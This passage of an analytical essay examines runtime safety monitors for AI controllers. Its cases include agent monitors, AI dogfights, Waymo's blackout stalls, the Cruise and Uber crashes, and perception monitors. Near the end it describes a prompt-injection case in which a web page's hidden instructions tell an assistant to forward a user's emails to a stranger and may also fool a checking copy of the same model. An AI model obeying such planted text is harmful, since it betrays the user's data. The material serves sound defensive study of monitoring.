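| | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 25.4% |
| Lighter monitor | 12% | 24.3% |
| Strict monitor | 78% | 18.0% |

Any drop in the agent's successes under the lighter monitor was too small to distinguish from chance. The strict monitor eliminated more than a quarter of the agent's successes, though it also prevented most of the harmful outcomes. Its judge had 3 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for the lighter monitor's, so a better judge would probably have correctly classified at least some of the blocked behaviour as safe.

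It is surprising that blocking 78% of calls did not do more damage. One possible reason is that an agent often tries again after a block, so a single obstacle can produce several blocked calls. Another is that the agent was a small model that failed three-quarters of the tasks even without the monitor, which left few successes for the monitor to prevent. A stronger agent would have more successes to lose, but it might also be better at finding a permitted way to finish. The result is good evidence that a monitor can substantially reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, but it is a poor guide to how large the reduction would be for today's best agents.

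### Dogfights in simulation and in the air

In air combat, a safety rule may forbid some of the behaviour that wins. In August 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of a contest between eight teams' AI systems flying simulated F-16s. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) explains that the laboratory's most advanced practice opponents learned by fighting copies of themselves, without human examples.

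The winner, an AI from the small company Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot and won all five rounds. According to the Center for Public Integrity, in the earlier rounds the AI turned straight towards its opponent, fired as it closed, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Pilots in training normally may not fly directly at each other or come within 500 feet. The rule is partly meant to prevent accidents, but it is also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

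Defense News reports that the simulated AI agents had not yet been trained in safety guidelines, combat training rules or the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. The human pilot tried evasive manoeuvres and survived longer in some rounds, but never fired a shot. DARPA's account, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), quotes the programme's manager describing the contest as a "limited environment".

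I estimate roughly that enforcing a 500-foot rule would end a head-on attack about 1.4 seconds earlier than a 100-foot miss would require, removing the seconds when the target is closest. Suppose two jets approach each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second, and only the AI's jet turns aside, at five times the acceleration of gravity. Moving 500 feet sideways takes about 2.5 seconds, so the jet has to start turning when the other is still 4,400 feet away. To miss by 100 feet, it can wait until the other is about 2,000 feet away.

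This assumes that the opponent flies straight. If the opponent turns the same way just as hard, the AI's turn creates no separation, so a monitor that allowed for this would have to forbid every head-on pass. Pilots in a training fight can agree on rules that exclude such a turn. Against a real enemy, who is not bound by those rules, the monitor would forbid many passes that would have been safe, because it could not distinguish them from the dangerous ones.

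Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the purpose of the flight. Passing within 100 feet of another jet is an unreasonable risk in training, where nobody should die. In a war, a commander might accept that risk, especially in an aircraft with no one on board. Someone has to decide which risks are unacceptable before anyone can write the monitor's rule.

DARPA and the US Air Force then moved AI agents to a real jet, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that engineers use to test flight software. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that AI agents flew it 12 times in December 2022, against simulated opponents, while staying within the boundaries of real airspace. It says a key reason engineers could change an agent and fly it again within hours was the jet's safety trip system, which cuts off the software under test when the aircraft reaches a limit. The flights also differed from the simulations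 in some ways, which DARPA (2023) said was to be expected.

In September 2023 the AI flew against a human pilot in another F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other in nose-to-nose engagements. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI, but never had to during the dogfights. The Debrief quotes the head of the test pilot school, James Valpiani, as saying that the AI broke none of the training rules during the campaign.

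Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies involved, gives some of the limits. A fight had to stop if the jet went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. During early flights, pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively when lining up a shot. Engineers added a limit on closing speed to its training, and Shield AI says this improved both its precision and its safety. If so, forbidding behaviour does not always make a system worse at its job. The limit may have helped here because an overly fast approach leaves little time to aim.

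Officials declined to say how often the AI won under these rules. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that they cited "national security", and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that they cited classification. The flights are evidence that AI can dogfight within safety rules under supervision, but they do not show how much the rules reduced its fighting ability. Even if the scores were public, comparing them with the 5–0 result in 2020 would not show this, because the agents, opponents and conditions had all changed.

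### Taking over gradually

A monitor can also forbid less by changing how it intervenes. A safety trip takes full control and usually ends whatever the jet was doing. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that this is too restrictive for aircraft that must operate close to their limits. They built a filter that mixes the pilot's commands with commands from a backup manoeuvre, and tested it on the X-62A in September 2024.

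The filter repeatedly simulates what would happen if the jet began the backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. It finds the smallest margin, *h*, that the jet would have from any limit along the way. It then sends the jet the command

*u* = (1 − *λ*)*u*<sub>pilot</sub> + *λu*<sub>backup</sub>, with *λ* = e<sup>−*βh*</sup>,

where *β* is a positive constant that engineers choose, not the miss rate from the earlier formulas. When *h* is zero or less, *λ* is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. Suppose *h* is a height above a minimum altitude and *β* is 0.01 per foot. With 300 feet to spare, the backup manoeuvre contributes 5% of the command. At 100 feet it contributes 37%, and at 30 feet 74%. As soon as the pilot steers away from the limit, the margin grows and the pilot's share of the command grows with it.

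The filter passed all 14 tests over five flights, including some in which a human pilot tried to break the limits. In one, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then to descend below 18,700, and the jet stayed between those altitudes. In another, the pilot pulled back hard to demand far more than the permitted four times the force of gravity. The jet slightly exceeded that limit because it takes a moment to respond to commands. The filter would treat an AI's commands the same way, although these flights did not test that.

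Like the gentler monitor in the braking example, the filter starts to intervene earlier than an abrupt monitor would. Its advantage is that the jet can fly along the boundary for as long as the pilot needs, whereas an abrupt monitor would abort the mission there.

The limits in these tests were fixed g-forces, altitudes and map boundaries. Keeping 500 feet from another fighter would be harder, because the filter would have to allow for a second pilot whose turns it can observe but not control.

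## Whether there is a safe action to fall back on

The level turn in the X-62A tests works as a fallback because a jet usually has empty sky to turn into. Many systems have no such safe action, so a monitor that correctly detects a danger can do little about it.

### Stopping, carrying on and refusing

Some systems can safely stop. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failed train that stops and that the operator then takes out of service. The passengers arrive late, but the signals keep other trains away. A train's monitor can therefore be very cautious without putting anyone in danger.

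Other systems have to keep working. An aircraft's fallback, for example, has to be able to fly and land. Cutting the power is the usual emergency stop for factory machines, but a two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints. Without power it falls, perhaps onto the person the stop was meant to protect. It would be safer for the robot to crouch first, but its balance control would have to work for another second or two.

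Refusing to act is harmful when a patient needs urgent treatment. Suppose an AI controls a pump that gives norepinephrine to a patient in septic shock. If the monitor rejects a dose and stops the pump, the patient's blood pressure may collapse within minutes. Continuing the previous dose is better, but that dose becomes less suitable as the patient's condition changes. Neither fallback makes the patient safe in the way that landing makes an aircraft safe, because the patient stays in danger until somebody provides the right treatment.

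Cars can usually stop, but how safe this is depends on where they stop. A car's fallback aims for what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has pushed for a minimum standard. He writes that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not pause, arguably belongs at Level 3, which still relies on a human to take over.

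### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars already treated dark signals as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

At some signals, however, the software asked remote staff to confirm its choice before the car went ahead. The blackout caused a backlog of these requests, and cars stood in the road waiting for an answer, not because of an automatic shutdown. Waymo suspended the service only later, in the evening. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts suspected a loss of phone signal, but it was published before Waymo explained the backlog.

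City officials held a hearing in March 2026. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages, that just over 800 of its cars had entered the blacked-out area, and that the company had about 70 remote assistants. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The city's transport authority, SFCTA, says people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. Emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

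When cars request help more often, the number stopped can rise disproportionately. Suppose there are 800 cars, each reaching a dark signal after every two minutes of driving, and 70 staff who take one minute to answer a request. If the cars request help at one signal in ten, the staff keep up, and about 38 cars are stopped at any time. If they request help at one signal in four, 2.5 times as often, the staff fall behind and about 240 cars are stopped, more than six times as many. The effect could be worse in practice because stopped cars hold up the traffic behind them. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis.

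A pause that is safe for one car may therefore be unsafe for a fleet. Waiting a minute at a junction is a sensible precaution for a single car, and a monitor that checks only that car would allow it. But the blackout affected hundreds of cars at once, so the fallback failed in all of them for the same reason. To show that pausing is safe, engineers need to estimate how many cars might pause together, and the company needs enough people to respond to them or move them.

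Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as trouble began. Waymo told the hearing that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the power company had been too optimistic about when the lights would return. When Waymo suspended service, it had the cars park and then brought them back to depots in groups. The fleet had a fallback, but Waymo used it too late. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want fleets above a certain size to require extra permits, to ensure that companies can handle large-scale failures.

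Waymo introduced the confirmation requests when it had far fewer cars. Wang reports that Waymo can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars do not have to request confirmation at dark signals. This should prevent the same backlog, but it removes a human check, so the AI's judgement at those junctions has to be good enough.

The change also does not address other events that affect many cars at once. ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November, the same week California announced its freeway ban, because several cars had got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

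### The Cruise crash

The Cruise crash of October 2023 shows that moving out of the way can be far worse than blocking the road. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and published a redacted version of Exponent's analysis in a filing to a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

The other car threw the woman into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped 1.8 seconds later with her underneath. It stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then began to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

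After a collision, the software chose between keeping the car where it was and moving it out of traffic, depending partly on which side of the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It therefore made the car pull over, whereas a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

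Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving by then. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. He suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have influenced the design.

A simpler rule, that the car stay still after any collision until a person had checked, would have worked better here. The software would have needed to detect only that a collision had happened, which it did correctly. But under this rule, cars would block lanes after minor bumps.

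This rule relies on remote staff, who were overwhelmed in the blackout. Collisions, however, usually happen to one car at a time, so a small team can respond quickly. Waiting for a human is a reasonable fallback for rare, separate events but a poor one for events that affect the whole fleet. An earthquake could cause both kinds of event at once.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Engineers would be unlikely to discover a fault that rare by driving test cars.

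The dragging ended because the trapped woman interfered with the wheels. The mismatch in their rotation put the car into what Cruise called a degraded state, which made it stop. Cruise had five such states, each with its own fallback:

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Works until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
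| 3 | A fault that reduces driving performance | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Uses a secondary system to slow down and steer clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

This is graded fallback, in which the car responds more drastically as it loses more of its ability to drive. But the grades depend on malfunctions that the car can detect. Nothing had malfunctioned before the crash, so the car was not in a degraded state when it misjudged where the woman was.

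### Control, limitation and shutdown

The layered systems of a nuclear plant adjust their response to how close the plant is to its limits. One example is the EPR, a large modern reactor whose power depends partly on control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the nuclear reaction as they move into the core. The design has 89 sets of rods, according to the *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*.

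1. Control functions run the plant. They keep the cooling water near its intended temperature by moving rods, at no more than about 30 inches a minute when withdrawing them, or by changing the amount of boron in the water.
2. Limitation functions act when a disturbance pushes the plant towards its operating limits. They can warn the operators or order a partial trip, which drops some of the rods and reduces power without shutting the reactor down.
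3. The protection system shuts the reactor down if measurements reach a protection limit.

EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), a safety report for the British version of the reactor, shows that one system handles both control and limitation and a separate system handles protection. Nuclear Engineering International notes that both systems use the same digital technology and act on the same rods. The British design adds different digital systems and one safety system that uses no computers, in case the two share a fault.

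The middle level works well because a reactor is still useful at lower power. Ordinary instruments can also measure the temperatures and pressures that matter.

Shutting down a nuclear reactor stops the nuclear reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat that has to be removed. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down after the earthquake as designed, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling. Stopping the reaction is therefore a safe fallback only if the cooling keeps working.

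### A middle layer when only AI can do the job

A robotaxi's equivalent of reduced power might be to drive more slowly or only as far as the next safe parking place, but something still has to drive the car in both cases.

The simplest option is to keep the same AI in charge under stricter limits, such as a lower speed. This makes sense if the trouble is heavy rain or a dirty sensor, because a slower car has more time to react. It helps much less if the AI has misunderstood the scene. The Cruise car, for example, never exceeded 8 miles per hour while it dragged the woman.

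Engineers could instead build a second AI with a smaller task, such as getting the car to the side of the road. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar middle layer for self-driving cars. A conventional backup guard provides the assurance, so the middle layer only has to make emergency braking rare.

This solution depends on having a safe last resort. Emergency braking often serves that purpose in a car, but there is no equivalent for an aircraft in flight or a patient in septic shock. If only an AI can do the job and stopping is unsafe, the second AI is the last layer as well as the middle one, so it needs as much assurance as the first.

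A human could also serve as the middle layer, as Waymo's remote staff did. This works if few systems need help at once and each can wait for it.

### A few minutes of reduced service

Advocates of monitors can reply that a fallback seldom has to do everything the main system does. An airliner that loses one of its two engines only has to reach a suitable airport on the other. A hospital pump can hold its last dose until a nurse arrives. Engineers can design and test these responses in advance, and each may have to work for only a few minutes.

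A short period of use greatly reduces how reliable the fallback has to be. Suppose the monitor intervenes *r* times per hour, the fallback runs for *t* hours each time, and it fails dangerously *λ* times per hour of use. Dangerous failures of the fallback then occur at a rate of about

*rtλ* per hour of operation.

If a car's monitor intervenes once in 1,000 hours, and the fallback runs for three minutes each time and fails once in 1,000 hours of use, the fallback will fail dangerously about once in 20 million hours of driving. Human drivers in the United States have about one death per 3 million hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. A fallback far too unreliable to drive all day could therefore be good enough to reach the side of the road.

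The weakness in this argument is *λ*, the fallback's failure rate, which may be high because the fallback takes over when conditions are already difficult. If it fails once in ten hours under those conditions, there is one dangerous failure in 200,000 hours of driving. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of fallback operation without a failure, or 60,000 interventions of three minutes each. At one intervention per 1,000 hours of driving, that would take 60 million hours, so engineers would have to stage nearly all the interventions in simulators or on test tracks and show that they resemble real emergencies.

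The advocates are right about the San Francisco blackout. Cummings told Axios that "California loses power all the time", and Waymo could have prepared its fleet for a large power cut. The reply is weaker for the Cruise crash, because Cruise had designed its fallback in advance, and the car dragged the woman while carrying it out. According to Koopman, Cruise staff described keeping track of a pedestrian in such a crash as an "insane hypothetical".

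Reduced service for a few minutes is also enough only if something better follows. A pump that holds its last dose is a good fallback in an intensive care unit with a nurse a few steps away. But if the hospital relies on the AI so much that it assigns one nurse to 40 pumps, a network fault could make all 40 need attention at once, and most patients would have to wait.

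## Whether the monitor catches the failures the AI makes

A safe fallback helps only if the monitor triggers it when the AI fails. The share of failures a monitor catches is a poor measure of its value, because some failures do far more harm than others. If an AI driver would dent 95 bumpers and hit 5 pedestrians in a year, a monitor that prevents only the dents catches 95% of the failures, but all 5 pedestrians are still hit.

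*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring how much safety a monitor adds, how much hazard remains, and how much the monitor reduces the system's availability. The remaining hazard depends on how often the monitor fails when the AI does.

### Two channels and the hardest cases

Some circumstances are hard for any system to interpret, so the AI controller and the monitor may fail in the same cases. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby call it "simplistic" to multiply the two failure rates as if the failures were independent. In their calculation, if each fails in one case out of 10,000, both fail in the same case only once in 100 million.

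If both channels fail only in the hardest 1% of situations, such as heavy rain at night, and each independently fails 1% of the time there, each channel still fails once in 10,000 cases overall. But both fail together in 1% × 1% × 1% of cases, or once in a million. That is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent across all situations.

More generally, if each channel has an overall failure rate *p*, and all the failures fall evenly within the same share *h* of situations, the two fail together at a rate of

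*h*(*p*/*h*)² = *p*²/*h*.

With *p* at one in 10,000, this gives a very wide range:

| Where the failures fall | How often both channels fail |
|---|---|
| Evenly across all situations | Once in 100 million cases |
| In the same 1% of situations | Once in a million |
| In the same 0.1% | Once in 100,000 |
| In the same 0.01%, where both always fail | Once in 10,000 |
| In different situations | Never |

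The monitor adds nothing if it and the AI always fail in the same situations, but if they fail in different ones, they fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. A monitor that fails once in 1,000 cases but works well where the AI is weak can therefore be more useful than one that fails once in 10,000 but shares the AI's weaknesses.

Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove that two channels fail independently. Showing with 95% confidence that both fail together less than once in 100 million cases would take about 300 million cases without a joint failure. They think engineers can still gain modest confidence in independence and detect signs that it is absent.

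One way to detect such signs is to run the monitor on cases in which the AI failed. In 300 such cases, a monitor that has the same hardest 1% of situations as the AI would miss about three, while an independent one would almost certainly miss none. But collecting 300 failures from an AI that fails once in 10,000 cases takes about three million cases, which have to include the strange ones. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels, as happened in the Cruise crash.

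### The safeguards in the Tempe car

Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe was a common-mode failure because ordinary planning and emergency braking relied on the same perception software. That software kept changing its label for the woman the car hit, which ruined its forecasts of her path. As a result, the planner did not slow the car for her, and the emergency routine did not trigger until the last moments.

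The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes those moments. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds, it relabelled her as a bicycle in the car's path, and that plan no longer worked. The software then began its one-second wait, called "action suppression", during which the operator was supposed to take over, but it did not alert the operator. If the car had braked immediately at its permitted maximum, and the brakes had acted at once, it would have hit her at roughly 18 miles per hour instead of 39.

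The car's factory-fitted Volvo system had its own radar and its own way of recognising pedestrians. It was off because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so each system could misinterpret the other's signals, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With the Volvo system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The real system might have done worse, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 miles per hour, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian protection was designed to work.

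By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its engineers had moved Uber's radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command takes priority, and the Volvo system now stayed on. The engineers had also removed action suppression and let the brakes build up force four times as quickly. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, down from 45.

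Bloomfield and Rushby call Uber's way of combining its sensors particularly poor and say that developers now use better methods, although nobody knows how to assure them. They also report that a US rule will make automatic emergency braking standard on cars and light trucks by September 2029.

The human operator was the last safeguard, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A human monitor can therefore become less effective as the AI improves. Software monitors are not prone to complacency, but they can also become less effective as the AI improves.

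### When training the AI weakens the monitor

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli looked for this effect in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car. The monitor used lidar and conventional software to track obstacles and ordered an emergency stop when the car got too close to one. The researchers saved five versions of the network, C1 to C5, as training progressed and tested each on the same 2,400 trips, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations.

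Each trip ran first without the monitor, until the car crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed it with the monitor on, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the same hazard. This also meant the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them.

They called the share of crashes that the monitor prevented its coverage. These are the results for three versions at two of the traffic levels, with crashes given per 100 kilometres:

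| Traffic | Version | Crashes without monitor | Coverage | Crashes with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | C1 | 95 | 76% | 22.8 |
| Default | C2 | 50 | 76% | 12.0 |
| Default | C5 | 29 | 57% | 12.5 |
| Twice the vehicles | C1 | 96 | 71% | 27.8 |
| Twice the vehicles | C2 | 69 | 75% | 17.3 |
| Twice the vehicles | C5 | 51 | 60% | 20.4 |

Between C1 and C2, the network improved, coverage held up, and the whole vehicle became much safer. Between C2 and C5, the network improved again but coverage dropped sharply. With twice the vehicles on the road, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 when both ran without the monitor, but 18% more often when both ran with it. The monitored vehicle was less safe with C5 than with C2 at all four traffic levels, though the difference in default traffic could be due to chance.

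Engineers who had measured the monitor's coverage with C2 and assumed it still applied to C5 would have expected an average of 10.7 crashes per 100 kilometres over the four levels, but the actual average was 17.4.

To understand the mechanism, let *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> be the rate at which the network would cause crashes of type *i*, and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> the share of those crashes that the monitor prevents. The vehicle's crash rate is then

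∑ *λ*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *c*<sub>*i*</sub>),

and the monitor's overall coverage is

∑ *λ*<sub>*i*</sub>*c*<sub>*i*</sub> / ∑ *λ*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Training changes the *λ*s. If it mainly removes crashes that the monitor would have prevented, coverage falls but the vehicle is no less safe. The same thing happened in the earlier dosing example, where retraining removed only dose jumps that the monitor could block.

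If the monitor handles each type of crash as well as before, the vehicle can become less safe only if at least one *λ* rises. This seems to have happened in the heavier traffic. Between C2 and C5, the crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from about 52 per 100 kilometres to 31, while those it could not prevent rose from about 17 to 20. Terrosi and colleagues did not break the crashes down by type, so the reason is unclear. Perhaps a network that has learned to avoid parked cars drives less cautiously through junctions, where other cars approach from the side and leave the monitor less time to react.

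These results are good evidence that the effect can occur, which is all that Terrosi and colleagues claim, but poor evidence of how common it is. Even C5 crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres without the monitor, far too often for use on the road, and its remaining failures may not resemble those of a mature system. The versions also came from a single course of training. Nobody seems to have since published a replication with better-trained networks or repeated training.

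One attraction of a separate monitor was that engineers could change the AI without repeating the monitor's proof. They still can if the monitor enforces a verified envelope whose assumptions are true, because it then stops every type of crash the proof covers. But they can't assume that a coverage figure measured by testing still applies after the AI changes. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to test the AI and the monitor together after every change to the AI.

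They also wondered whether training the AI on the monitor's own alerts would reduce coverage further. Researchers already train controllers this way. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) describes a monitor that issues a warning when it estimates that a neural controller might soon break a rule. The warnings then supply new training data for repairing the controller.

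By the formula above, this kind of training should mostly remove failures that the monitor already catches. That is still useful because the monitor then intervenes less often. To reduce the failures the monitor misses, engineers need examples from other sources, such as crashes and near misses that raised no alert.

### Monitors of AI perception

The monitor in that experiment had its own sensor and ignored how the network interpreted the scene. Other monitors try to detect when an AI has misread what is in front of it. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, review the main designs:

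| What the monitor uses | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own estimate of its uncertainty | In theory, a reliable estimate is all a monitor needs | Accurate methods are too slow for real-time use, and fast ones are unreliable |
| The input, such as a camera image | Engineers can build it separately from the network | It may not predict which inputs this particular network gets wrong |
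| Activity inside the network | It reflects how the network has processed the image | Nobody has settled which layers to monitor |
| The network's output, such as a confidence score | The score is easy to obtain | Networks are often confident when they are wrong |

Ferreira and colleagues say that current research does not show definitively how well these methods work. Researchers evaluate them in different ways and get conflicting results. In an earlier study, Ferreira and co-workers retested several methods and got unsatisfactory results, although the original papers had reported good ones.

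Many researchers test whether a monitor can recognise unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) inputs rather than mistakes, and the two overlap only partly. Suppose a network examines 1,000 images, of which 100 are unlike anything in its training data. It misreads 20 of the unfamiliar images and 18 of the 900 familiar ones. A monitor that recognises unfamiliar images perfectly would flag all 100, including 80 that the network read correctly, and would miss 18 of the 38 mistakes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) reports experiments on popular datasets in which very good scores at spotting unfamiliar inputs gave a false impression of safety. Ranking monitors by those scores also failed to identify the best error detectors.

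Even a monitor that detected every mistake would treat many harmless ones as urgent. Failing to detect a car 80 metres away matters at 60 miles per hour but hardly at 5. Ferreira and colleagues suggest using a system's hazard analysis to work out which perception errors are dangerous in which circumstances, but know of no one who has applied this to monitors of AI perception.

### FAME's test on silent failures

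*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents one of the better recent results on silent failures, which are confident but wrong outputs that trigger no error message. Its system, FAME, turns a written safety requirement into a precise rule about how signals may change over time, then generates a small monitor that checks that rule.

FAME was tested in a driving simulator on YOLOv4, a neural network that detects objects in camera images. The rule applied to anything the network classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. While the object stayed in that area, the network had to keep detecting it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the network.

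In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. Yang and Wang then ran 100 harder scenarios with rain, fog, low sun and partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed the requirement in 31 of these, and the monitor detected 29 of the failures, or 93.5%. In one, glare caused the network to miss a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames, and the monitor detected that a tracked pedestrian had disappeared at close range.

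In the two failures the monitor missed, the network had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule covered only objects the network classified as pedestrians, so it did not apply. It also would not have applied to the woman in Tempe, because Uber's software never labelled her a pedestrian.

Yang and Wang propose to close this gap with a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. A simulator can check that rule because it has a record of what every object really is. Without such a record, a monitor in a car on the road would need its own way of recognising pedestrians, which brings back the problem of finding a second perception system that fails in different situations from the first.

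The 93.5% also covers breaches of only one requirement, and some were much less serious than others. In one of the 29 breaches the monitor detected, the network's confidence dipped for three frames when a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, but the network never lost the pedestrian. With only 31 failures, the true detection rate in such scenarios could plausibly be between about 79% and 99%. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% of runs, which would be far too high if each alarm made a car brake hard. Yang and Wang tested one network in one simulator, and they did not measure whether the car avoided hitting anyone after the monitor raised an alarm.

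FAME is therefore a useful, lightweight way to detect inconsistent perception, but it offers much less protection against perception that is consistently wrong.

### Language models that guard themselves

Consistent mistakes are a particular danger when a language model checks its own work. McDermid and colleagues at York warn against relying on a language model to guard itself. Suppose an assistant reads a web page containing hidden instructions to forward the user's emails to a stranger. If a second copy of the same model reads the page to decide whether forwarding them is safe, the instructions may mislead it too. The assistant and its checker are the two channels here, and both are likely to fail in the same small share of cases.

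Giving the second copy different instructions, or hiding the web page from it, may help. Using a model from another developer may help more, though the two models were probably trained on much of the same text. Ferrando (2025) proposes a different kind of checker based on runtime verification, in which conventional software compares what the system does with a formal rule, such as a ban on sending emails to anyone outside an approved list. Because the software only applies the rule, hidden text cannot persuade it to allow a forbidden action.

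Ferrando also wants language models to help people write the formal rules. This could bring back the common weakness, because a model that misunderstands a policy may write that misunderstanding into the rule. The risk is easier to manage than when a model judges every action, because a person can review a rule once, before anyone relies on it.

An imperfect second channel can still be useful. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than systems with a single component, and they cite evidence that groups of perception systems outperform their individual members. However, it is difficult to show how much diversity helps in a particular system.

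A monitor can improve safety even when its failures overlap with the AI's. When both channels fail only in the hardest 1% of situations, they fail together 100 times as often as independence would predict, but still 100 times less often than either channel fails overall. Two channels can never fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, adding the monitor made every version of the network safer, although the simulation's design ruled out crashes caused by needless braking. Engineers therefore have good reason to give a monitor different sensors and a different design from the AI's, even if they cannot quantify the benefit in their safety case.
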